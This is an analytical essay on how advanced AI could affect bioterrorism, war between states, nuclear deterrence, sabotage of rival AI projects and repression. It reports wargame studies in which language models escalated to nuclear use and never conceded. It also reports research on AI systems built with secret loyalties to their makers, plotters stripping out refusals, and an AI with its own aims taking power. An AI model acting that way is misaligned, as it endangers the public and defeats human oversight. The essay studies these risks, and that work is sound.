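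Amodei wants AI companies to block dangerous answers and supports mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Anthropic's filters account for nearly 5 per cent of the cost of running some of its models. Because a competitor could save money by leaving such filters out, he thinks legislation may be necessary. He doubts most international cooperation on AI but sees some chance of it on biological terrorism, because dictators do not want that either.

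If prevention fails, health services can detect an outbreak early with monitoring systems, then distribute vaccines, treatments and protective equipment. Amodei expects these measures to be slower than an attack, because a disease spreads by itself while people have to organise the response. If 100 people are infected and the number doubles every three days, about 100,000 will be infected after a month. In January 2020, Moderna finalised the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genome, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Faster design by AI could have saved two days at most, while testing and production took most of the year.

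Some defences can be in place before an attack. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend stockpiling advanced protective equipment and installing ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, which both work before anyone has identified the disease. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, preventing 70 per cent of those infections would cut that number to 0.9, and the outbreak would shrink. Amodei accepts that new technology might eventually favour the defender, but governments would have to equip a very large number of buildings without knowing whether an attack would come.

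## Why new weapons could make war more likely

More destructive weapons can make war less likely, because the worse two governments expect a war to be, the more each should be willing to give up to avoid it. Nuclear weapons probably helped to keep the United States and the Soviet Union from fighting each other. Anyone who argues that AI will make war more likely therefore has to explain why two governments that would both lose by fighting might still fail to reach a deal.

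### Why states fight when they could make a deal

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why two sides go to war when fighting destroys lives and wealth and leaves them less to share. In principle, they could agree in advance on roughly the division that a war would produce, and both keep what the war would have destroyed.

Suppose two states dispute territory worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning a war and taking all of it, and the war would do 0.1 worth of damage to each side. Fighting is then worth 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.4, to each. Both do better than that under any split that gives one state between 0.4 and 0.6 and the other the rest. Fearon calls these possible deals the bargaining range. If one state's chance of winning were 80 per cent, its share would have to lie between 0.7 and 0.9, but the range would be just as wide. A new weapon that makes one state stronger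 therefore gets it a better deal, but does not by itself give either side a reason to fight.

The argument assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling with their country's survival, and that the states can divide what they are disputing or compensate each other for it. Fearon thinks both assumptions are usually reasonable, though he names Hitler as a possible exception to the first.

Deals can still fail if the states disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has a 65 per cent chance, each expects 0.55 from war, and no split gives both that much. They could try to correct each other's estimates, but each has reasons to bluff or keep secrets. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia badly underestimated Japan's army. Japan could not correct this by announcing how good its forces were, because Russia would not have believed it, and revealing its war plan would have made winning harder.

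AI could make such disagreements more common, because much of the military power it adds is hard to display. A government can parade its missiles through the capital, but if it reveals which software flaws it can exploit, its rival will fix them.

A large advantage to attacking first can also make every deal unstable. If whichever state attacks first has a 65 per cent chance of winning, attacking is worth 0.55 to each, and again no split can satisfy both. Fearon compares such states to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. He doubts that this problem often causes a war on its own. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks the advantage more often narrows the bargaining range and makes other disagreements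 harder to settle.

AI could make surprise more valuable in cyberspace. But Fearon guesses in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues that AI would help defenders more than attackers on land, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors and weapons can find and hit them.

### Fear of a stronger rival

An expected change in power can lead to war even when both states agree on each side's chance of winning. Suppose two states dispute a territory that yields a payoff of 1 in every period, and the winner of a war keeps it permanently. War does lasting damage that lowers each side's payoff by 0.1 per period. Each state has a 50 per cent chance of winning today, but from the next period one state's chance will be 90 per cent.

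If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.4 per period. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole yield of 1 in the current period. After that, the rising state could get 0.8 per period (0.9 − 0.1) by fighting and will not accept less, so the declining state will get at most 0.2 per period.

| Later periods that count | Declining state's total if it fights now | Its total from peace, at best |
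|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 3.0 |

The declining state gains from war if it values more than three later periods as much as the present one. This assumes that the rising state does not use all its new strength. If it did, it could demand the whole yield, and the declining state would gain from war even if it valued only two later periods that much.

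Both states would be better off splitting the yield evenly forever. The rising state would promise this today to avoid an attack while it is weak, but nobody could hold it to the promise once it was strong. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. As Fearon points out, the declining state fights because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime, even if it does not expect its rival to attack.

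Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism behind preventive wars, wars caused by first-strike advantages, and some disputes over strategic places such as the Golan Heights, where giving up ground also weakens a state's defences. In his general condition, bargaining breaks down when

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what the rising state and the declining state could each secure by fighting in period t. B is the total value of the present and all future yields, and δ (delta) is how much a state values the next period compared with this one. The left side measures how much power the rising state gains in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, or what the two states save by not fighting.

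If δ is 0.9 in the example, the yields are worth 10 in total. Each state could secure 4 by fighting now, and the rising state could secure 8 by waiting one period. The left side is 3.2 (0.9 × 8 − 4) and the right side is 2 (10 − 8), so the declining state attacks.

The speed of the change matters as well as its size. If the rising state's chance of winning climbed to 90 per cent in four equal steps, the declining state could take the whole yield for four periods instead of one. War would then leave the declining state better off only if more than twelve periods after that counted, instead of more than three.

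A technology explosion like the one MacAskill and Moorhouse expect would compress decades of military change into a few years. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive lead in AI by 2030 would be in the position of the declining state, even if its forecast was wrong. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, agrees with Mitre that such beliefs can matter as much as the technology itself.

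Sarah Kreps concludes that the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, takes the opposite view in the same collection, arguing that competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security. Powell's condition gives another reason to doubt that speed is safe. A quick race would leave less time for wrong guesses about a rival's progress, but it would also shift power more each year, which makes promises worthless.

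The historical evidence is mixed on how often governments act on such fears. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between Europe's great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, although the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons until 1949 and good reason to expect it to end.

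A state that is behind may also see a better option than war. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let American companies build AGI first, copy what they can through espionage, and then put it to use faster. An attack on the American projects would destroy the research they hoped to copy.

War between nuclear powers would also do far more damage than the 0.1 in the example. Preventive war in the example is no longer worthwhile once it does 0.2 of damage to each side per period, however much the future counts. A government facing a nuclear-armed rival should therefore be tempted to attack only if it thinks it can keep the fighting limited or escape retaliation.

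### Whether AI could prevent nuclear retaliation

Nuclear states protect themselves mainly through a second strike, the ability to launch a nuclear retaliation after an enemy attacks first. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways AI might weaken this ability. Better analysis of sensor data might reveal submarines at sea or mobile missile launchers on land. Better defences might stop the missiles that survived the first attack. AI might also produce deceptions so elaborate that a government could not tell what was happening.

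These methods would be more effective together. Suppose a state has 100 hidden warheads, an attacker destroys 95 per cent of them, and the attacker's defences stop 80 per cent of the rest. On average, one warhead would get through, compared with 20 if the attacker had waited and faced all 100. Imperfect defences are therefore much more useful to a state that strikes first, which is one reason rivals find them threatening. Even so, the attacker in this example would have about a 67 per cent chance of being hit by at least one warhead.

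Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AI is unlikely to make either a disarming attack or a near-perfect defence reliable. One reason is that a disarming attack cannot be rehearsed. He also relies on work by the RAND researcher Edward Geist. Finding every hidden weapon means combining readings from a vast number of sensors, and Geist argues that this problem may be too complex for any computer, however intelligent the software. A cyberattack on a rival's command systems would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Even without AGI, the defender could also isolate its command systems more strictly and find other ways to deliver its weapons.

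Other kinds of power count for little against a state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. North Korea's economy, for example, is tiny compared with those of the United States, China and South Korea, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares conventional war to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares most about the dispute can win the auction even if it is weaker. AI could therefore make a country much stronger in conventional war without helping it much in a nuclear crisis.

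Amodei is less sure that deterrence would survive. He worries that a country with much more powerful AI might find ways to track submarines or interfere with the satellites that detect launches. It might also dominate other countries through surveillance and propaganda, without there ever being a clear moment for a nuclear response. He accepts that deterrence may hold, but thinks it is too risky to rely on.

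The worry about propaganda does not depend on better ways to find submarines, so Fearon's technical arguments do not address it. Fearon separately replies that AI propaganda is more likely to leave people distrustful and divided than to make most of them obey one master. Experience with social media so far supports him, although a divided country may still be too weak to resist a rival's demands.

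AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never made a disarming strike reliable. The case against a reliable strike is strong, since an attacker would need nearly everything to work the first time. But Fearon accepts that states would answer even a modest threat to their weapons by building more of them or operating them in more dangerous ways. A government that feared losing its missiles might prepare to launch them as soon as its sensors reported an attack, leaving only minutes to notice a mistake. In 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. If AI made warning systems easier to deceive, officers in his position would have less reason to trust either an alarm or their doubts about it.

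Fearon therefore considers a planned surprise attack unlikely and worries more about an intense crisis in which each government fears that the other is about to strike.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments that fear a rival's AI project but cannot risk a nuclear war to stop it may try to sabotage it. Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, want to build a system of deterrence on the threat of such sabotage. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

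Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a successful bid for superintelligence would threaten every other state, because the leading state could dominate its rivals if it kept control of its AI and would endanger everyone if it lost control. They expect rivals to disable any such project before it succeeds, and they think governments that understand this will not attempt one. Rivals would escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities.

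They argue that the AI superpowers are already in this situation, because large data centres are so exposed. Burying one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building it on the surface and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. Rivals could still recruit insiders, hack the project or sabotage it during construction.

A threat to sabotage dangerous projects works only if governments can recognise those projects. Mueller expects outsiders to struggle to track a rival's progress towards AGI with any precision. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe write in the same collection that military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would need access to military and commercial secrets. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to train a more powerful model.

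Hendrycks and colleagues would rely partly on spying and partly on inspections, which states could demand under threat of sabotage. They also suggest letting AI systems inspect a rival's code and report only whether the site is building a dangerous new model. This might protect the rival's other secrets, which human inspectors would remember. The idea is promising, but Hendrycks and colleagues call it speculative, and both sides would have to trust the inspector's software.

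The states would also have to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance, which is harder to recognise than a nuclear explosion was during the Cold War. Hendrycks and colleagues are most concerned about projects that hand AI research over to AI completely. Companies are approaching that point gradually. OpenAI's agents, for example, doubled their success rate on short research tasks between March and October 2026, but no stage of that improvement marked a bid for dominance.

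Governments could announce a red line in advance, but Mueller notes that a rival can then safely go right up to it. A vaguer threat might keep the rival further away, but the rival could misjudge where the danger begins. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer clarity and want states to explain beforehand how they would respond at each stage.

Sabotage could also start the war it is meant to prevent. The victim might respond by attacking the saboteur's AI projects, but Mueller points out that a state losing the race might welcome that exchange because it would lose less than its rival. The victim would therefore have to threaten something worse to deter sabotage. To limit the damage, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities and developing cyberattacks so that states need not use missiles. They also want to keep advanced chips away from reckless governments and terrorists.

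Secret sabotage can also be mistaken for an accident, because training an AI model often goes wrong for innocent reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage, since it gives the saboteur cover. But if the victim blames a software bug, it learns nothing about its rival's determination and tries again. A government that mistakes a bug for sabotage may retaliate against a state that did nothing. Sabotage may also not stop a determined government for long. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a model, damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, but Iran repaired the plant and later enriched far more uranium.

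In Fearon's bargaining model, sabotage is a substitute for preventive war. It harms both sides less, but that also means a smaller expected shift in power is enough to make it tempting. Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues also weakens the case for sabotage, because if AGI would not let a state escape nuclear retaliation, its rivals do not need to take such a risk to stop it. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a convincing description of what frightened governments might do, but it is much less convincing as a way to keep them at peace.

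### Language models in simulated crises

Governments will make these decisions partly on the advice of AI systems. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Language models can still shape the intelligence reports and lists of options that those people read.

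In 2024, Rivera and co-authors had language models run invented countries in a wargame. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In another experiment that year, Lamparth and co-authors found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Companies have long since replaced the models used in both studies.

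*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in two-player games where each player led a nuclear-armed superpower. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, making 21 games. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

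At least one side made nuclear threats or displays in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when losing. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other backed down only 25 per cent of the time.

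GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a time limit, and lost all four of them to other models. When the scenario set a deadline, it won six out of eight games and used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight. Testing it only without a deadline would have made it look much safer than it was.

Payne also built accidents into the game. Occasionally the computer replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive action, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident. Such an accident is more dangerous when a leader has already escalated almost to all-out war. Accidents took GPT-5.2 to all-out nuclear war twice, after it had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider nuclear campaign in the other.

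These results do not mean that a model advising a real government would recommend nuclear weapons most of the time. Twenty-one games are a small sample, and no lives were at stake in them. The game rewarded winning, and its instructions described one of the two leaders as inclined to take risks. The scenarios with deadlines also differed from the others in ways besides the deadline, so Payne could not completely isolate the effect of time pressure. He had no human players in the same game for comparison.

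Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (an American think tank) and Scale AI, ran a simpler but much larger test. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises that might escalate. The researchers varied some of the wording and which country faced the decision, then gave every version to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models had to choose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

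Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers about crises, and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. The results probably differ so much from Payne's because Jensen and colleagues asked for a single piece of advice, whereas Payne's models were trying to beat an opponent who kept escalating.

The advice was also inconsistent. All five answers to the same question about a crisis agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of these questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some of its answers and neither in others. Two officers who asked a model the same question could therefore get very different advice.

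The models also chose nuclear threats or attacks more often for some countries than for others, on average in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some countries' real strategies depend more heavily on nuclear threats. They had no expert answers for comparison, and a multiple-choice question leaves out much of what governments do in a crisis, such as consulting allies or asking for more information.

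Both studies tested models that were no longer the most advanced by December 2026, and newer models may behave differently. The studies still give good reason not to judge a model by one answer or one kind of scenario. The danger is greatest if both sides in a crisis rely on models that treat every concession as a defeat.

### How AI could make war less likely

AI could also help governments find the deals available under Fearon's model. If two states each think they have a 65 per cent chance of winning, no split satisfies both. If better intelligence lowered both estimates to 55 per cent, each would expect 0.45 from war, and an even split would satisfy both. Kreps expects AGI to improve prediction and reduce such misunderstandings.

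More accurate information does not always lead to peace. Powell observes that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew more certain of Hitler's aims. AI could also help governments deceive their rivals, not just understand them. Some uncertainty may even reduce the risk of war. Fearon suggests that if commanders cannot be sure whether an enemy has broken into their computers, they will be less confident that a complicated attack will work, and so less willing to start one.

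Verification could ease commitment problems by making promises more credible. If a rising state could prove that it was not turning its lead in AI into weapons, its rival would have less reason to attack. The AI inspectors that Hendrycks and colleagues propose might allow this without exposing other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel whose standards would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Companies would have a reason to join because outsiders could lose access to valuable markets. But a civilian lead can become a military one, since a richer country can afford more weapons and adapt its civilian models for war.

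The leading state could instead share some of the technology to keep its rival from falling so far behind. In the example, this would keep the odds close to even, so the declining state would have no reason to fight. Mueller lists technology-sharing among the rewards that could discourage an attack, though he considers reassurance an ambitious goal for the United States and China while their rivalry is so intense.

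Language models might help to draft such agreements, even though they refused to concede anything in Payne's games. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions, this time letting the models reject all the listed answers and propose something else. On arms control, where the original choice was whether to cooperate, the models made their own proposal in 14 of 24 answers. All 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

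## Repression that needs fewer people

Every ruler depends on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders, warn the ruler's opponents or change sides. Amodei argues that this dependence limits how repressive today's autocracies can be, because people often refuse to carry out acts they find too cruel. An autocracy that replaced these people with AI would not face that limit.

### Why rulers depend on other people

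In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists call the people whose support keeps a ruler in power the "winning coalition". In a democracy it includes enough voters to win an election. In a dictatorship it may be a few hundred generals, security chiefs and party bosses, and the ruler survives by giving each of them more than a rival could credibly offer. A small coalition is easier to satisfy, because a ruler with $1 billion a year to share out can give 10,000 supporters only $100,000 each, but can give 100 supporters $10 million each.

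These supporters are also best placed to remove the ruler. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders overthrew 205 of them, while popular uprisings removed only 32.

The many people who carry out a government's orders have little say in how it rules, but they can bring it down by refusing together. In March 1917, strikes and bread shortages brought huge crowds onto the streets of Petrograd, then the Russian capital. Tsar Nicholas II ordered the garrison to end the disorder, and on 11 March soldiers, including men of the Volynsky regiment, shot dead dozens of people. The next morning the Volynsky men refused to go out again, killed their commander and set off to win over other regiments. By evening more than 60,000 soldiers had joined the revolt. The tsar's senior generals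 advised him to abdicate, and he did so on 15 March.

One person's refusal is seldom enough to stop a crackdown. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing. The government court-martialled him, other commanders obeyed, and in June the army killed at least hundreds of people on its way to Tiananmen Square. A soldier who would never mutiny alone may do so when he sees his regiment wavering, but refusal would not spread this way among robots.

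AI can do some of these jobs much better than others. Censors and informers mostly gather and read information, which computers do well. Clerks, analysts and judges apply rules to cases, and AI can already draft much of their work. Soldiers and riot police have to be physically present, and machines are still poor substitutes for them. Soldiers, whose refusal to obey ended the tsar's rule, are therefore among the hardest to replace.

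### Amodei's four tools

Amodei lists four ways in which AI could strengthen an autocracy: autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice.

The drone swarm he imagines would suppress dissent by following every citizen. No government has anything like this, and police robots do far less. *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) reports that police in a district of Hangzhou introduced a humanoid robot in March 2025 to work alongside drones, legged robots and driverless cars. Chinese police robots are allowed to identify suspicious behaviour and give people directions, but not to arrest anyone. The police describe them as "digital assistants, not digital deciders". Weber expects robots to start making arrests as they improve.

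A small drone can fly for about half an hour, so if recharging takes an hour, watching one person around the clock takes three drones. Watching all of China's 1.4 billion people would take 4.2 billion drones, but a government that followed only one person in a thousand would need about 4.2 million, roughly twice what Ukraine made in 2024. It would still need people to repair the drones, and other ways to watch its targets indoors.

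Surveillance is much further along. China has about 700 million cameras, or one for every two people, and Weber writes that police can use the latest language models to search hundreds of thousands of them for someone such as a person in a green hoodie. Two groups of neighbouring provinces and cities, home to more than a fifth of the population, have begun pooling their data. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes proposals from Chinese companies and state institutions to feed camera footage, social media posts and social workers' reports into AI models that would predict trouble. Proposals and patents describe what their sellers hope to build, and working systems may be well behind them. In September 2026, Hong Kong announced plans for its own AI "City Brain", according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026).

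AI also lets a state monitor people it used to struggle to understand. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that the Chinese government is paying for language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. The government says openly that it wants to monitor and control what people say in these languages. Commercial models handle them too poorly for that, and companies have little reason to improve the models for so few customers.

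Amodei thinks a powerful AI that could read all electronic communications might produce a complete list of everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. Such a list would contain many mistakes if the government were looking for something rare. Suppose 1 in 10,000 people in China would organise a protest (about 140,000 people), and an AI system judges 99 per cent of people correctly. It would find nearly all the organisers, but it would also wrongly accuse about 14 million others. A government that punished them all would need many jailers and make many enemies. It could more easily use the list to decide whom to watch, or accept the errors because fear of a false accusation also keeps people quiet.

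AI already does much of China's online censorship. Ryan and colleagues describe systems that scan huge amounts of material and delete banned content within seconds. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell such systems to smaller companies, which are legally required to censor their own users. But the researchers reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that companies still need people for cultural and political judgement. The researchers expect better AI to reduce that need.

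The Chinese government also controls what the models tell people. A national standard requires developers to test a model on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk. The rules forbid calls to overthrow the state and content that harms the country's image. In CIVICUS's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), Ryan argues that the state now uses generative AI to distort how people understand events as well as to hide information from them.

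Amodei fears much stronger propaganda, in which a personal AI agent learns about someone over years and gradually shapes all their opinions. He thinks this could amount to brainwashing many or even most people. The effect measured so far is far smaller. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with language models. A single conversation moved opinions by an average of several points on a 100-point scale. Nobody has tested what years of such conversations would do, especially to people with no access to opposing views.

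Rulers have reason to fear AI propaganda too. China's Ministry of State Security has warned that cheap, convincing, human-sounding text could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, according to Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026). A government that controls the country's websites and chatbots has a large advantage in a propaganda contest, but the warning suggests that China's government is not sure of winning one.

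Amodei also imagines a "virtual Bismarck", named after the Prussian statesman who unified Germany, that would give a ruler strategic advice and help coordinate the other three tools. The systems in use in 2026 are closer to dispatchers. Chinese city systems recommend where police should patrol and how many officers to send. Weber reports that in March 2025 the computer maker Lenovo introduced a system that can also carry out decisions, starting in the cities of Wuyishan and Yichang. People set its goals and approve the most important steps. Running a city's services is very different from statecraft. Bismarck owed much of his success to knowing when to stop, but the models in Payne's simulated nuclear crises never made a concession.

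### Whether surveillance prevents unrest

The best evidence that AI strengthens a dictatorship comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The paper compares 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats across China between 2014 and 2020 with what local security agencies bought from facial-recognition software companies.

Unrest led police to buy more software. When unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area below a province, rose by one standard deviation (about 18 incidents in a quarter), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as a city's rapid growth, could have caused both, so the researchers repeated the test using only the part of unrest that they could predict from local weather on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. A thunderstorm can keep protesters at home, but it gives the police no other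 reason to change how much software they buy. The estimated effect in this test was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

It was harder to tell whether the software worked, because the agencies that had the most had often bought it in response to unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore measured how much unrest increased when the weather favoured it. The increase was about a quarter smaller where past purchases of AI were one standard deviation higher, and about half as large where agencies had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools.

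The study also found that police departments hired significantly fewer officers a year after buying AI, and that a larger share of the new recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. These changes suggest that AI was replacing some patrol officers and creating work for analysts, although lower hiring does not necessarily mean a smaller force.

These results are uncertain partly because the AI purchases, unlike the weather, were not random. Agencies that bought more AI may also have tightened control in ways the researchers could not see, although accounting for police hiring hardly changed the result. The estimate of a one-quarter reduction is also imprecise, and two of its four versions are not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The data come from news reports, which miss some unrest, and end before governments could use today's language models. Beraja and colleagues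 do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

The same research found that repression also helps pay for better technology. Within two years of winning a first security contract in a place with recent unrest, companies produced about 49 per cent more software, including products for ordinary businesses, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys AI to control its own people may therefore make the same tools better and cheaper for others.

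Large crowds have gathered despite this surveillance. In November 2022, thousands of people in several Chinese cities protested against covid lockdowns, in what Weber calls probably the largest anti-government demonstrations since 1989. Many in Shanghai were mourning ten people who had died in a fire more than 3,000 kilometres away. In 2024, tens of thousands of students began cycling overnight from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng. The authorities had watched the rides for weeks, but the size of the crowds still shocked them. Weber concludes that no number of cameras and robots will contain the unrest if the party stops delivering prosperity. The government survived the 2022 protests, and police reportedly used phone data to trace participants, but within weeks the government dropped most of the lockdown restrictions.

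China's security services still depend on huge numbers of people. Weber quotes the political scientist Minxin Pei, who credits millions of informers and spies, many of them unpaid, with suppressing more dissent than cameras or AI. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, Rinaldi and Mei (2026) describe AI as a workaround for a fragmented security bureaucracy that Xi Jinping has not managed to unify. They warn that it may create new weaknesses while removing old ones. Official accounts are more enthusiastic. *AI-empowered safety* (2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, cites AI as a main reason criminal cases fell by 12.8 per cent in 2025, but a national total doesn't show how much of the fall, if any, was due to AI.

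A government might also keep all its police and use AI to enforce laws it could not enforce before. China's Ethnic Unity Law, which took effect in mid-2026, forbids parents from teaching their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Lopez and Ottinger argue in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (2026) that only AI could realistically supply the labour to enforce a law that reaches so far into homes and classrooms. Used this way, AI would make repression more thorough but would not reduce the government's dependence on people.

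### Seizing power with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a small group could also use AI to take power, even in a democracy. Plotters have always needed many people to cooperate, or at least to stand aside, and Davidson and his co-authors think AI could remove that obstacle. Filan (2025) interviews Davidson about the paper in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

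Events in South Korea in December 2024 showed how repression can fail when soldiers don't carry out orders. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the special forces later testified that he was ordered to drag lawmakers out of the chamber and did not do it. Lawmakers voted to end martial law within three hours of the declaration.

Smaller plots are also easier to keep secret. If each person who knows about a coup has a 1 per cent chance of giving it away, a plot of 100 people has about a 63 per cent chance of leaking, while a plot of five has about a 5 per cent chance.

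Davidson and his co-authors describe three dangers. The head of a state or company could use AI systems that obey only that leader to replace staff who might object. People who build AI could secretly make it loyal to themselves, and governments and armies might then adopt it without knowing about that loyalty. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. These dangers become serious only once AI can do most of the work that a government or an army now needs people for. An elected leader with an automated civil service may reach that point well before anyone has an automated army.

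The proposed safeguards aim to keep many people involved. Developers should train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and should let outside experts check the systems for hidden loyalties. Several independent institutions should have access to the most powerful systems, so that each can check the others. Governments should set rules for how officials and soldiers use AI, and no single person should control all of a country's military AI.

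Training AI to refuse would restore some, but not all, of the protection that human soldiers provide. In a constitutional crisis, both sides usually claim that the law supports them. Human officers would reach different conclusions and argue about them, but copies of one model would probably all decide the same way. The plotters might also have access to the training process and could remove the refusals before they acted.

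Amodei likewise fears that a handful of people could run a drone army, and he suggests that branches of government other than the executive help oversee it. He would completely rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda in democracies. He notes that the US Constitution probably does not stop the government from recording every conversation in public places. In the past, nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He supports new laws against this, and perhaps a constitutional amendment. He also wants other countries to treat the worst uses of AI for repression as crimes against humanity.

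People who use AI to seize power would also have to trust it. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups*, a version of the argument posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that plotters who do without human helpers cannot easily use humans to keep the AI in check. If the AI had aims of its own, they would have given it an excellent opportunity to take power for itself. This is a good reason for plotters to hesitate, but people who try to overthrow governments are often willing to take large risks.

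### Whether such a regime could last indefinitely

Some researchers think a dictatorship with advanced AI might never end. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could preserve a regime's aims exactly, because computers can store many copies of information and correct any errors. AI systems that shared those aims could then enforce them for as long as the regime faced no stronger opponent, perhaps for millions of years. Amodei does not forecast that far ahead, but he thinks people without powerful AI of their own would find such a government very hard to overthrow.

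Making a regime last indefinitely is much harder than making it last longer. A regime with a 5 per cent chance of falling each year has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving for a century. If AI cut the yearly risk to 0.5 per cent, the chance of surviving for a century would rise to about 61 per cent, which would be terrible for the people living under the regime. The chance of surviving for a thousand years would still be below 1 per cent. Raising that chance to 50 per cent would require a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,400, so AI would have to remove nearly every cause of collapse, including causes nobody has thought of.

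A dictator's death in office rarely ends the regime. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in roughly nine cases out of ten. An AI system that continued to follow a dead ruler's instructions would therefore remove a risk that most regimes already manage. It could also create a new risk, since the instructions might fail badly a century later and nobody would have the authority to change them.

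Rivals inside the regime are a greater threat, as Svolik's figures show. A dictator with an obedient robot army would not have to worry about mutinous regiments, but someone would still have to maintain the data centres, hold the access codes and approve changes to the software. Rivals might need only to capture the controls to command the army, whereas the rebels of 1917 had to win over tens of thousands of soldiers. The ruler could use AI to watch the few people with access far more closely than any tsar watched his generals. The ruler could also divide the controls so that several people had to agree before the machines would act, but would then depend on a coalition again.

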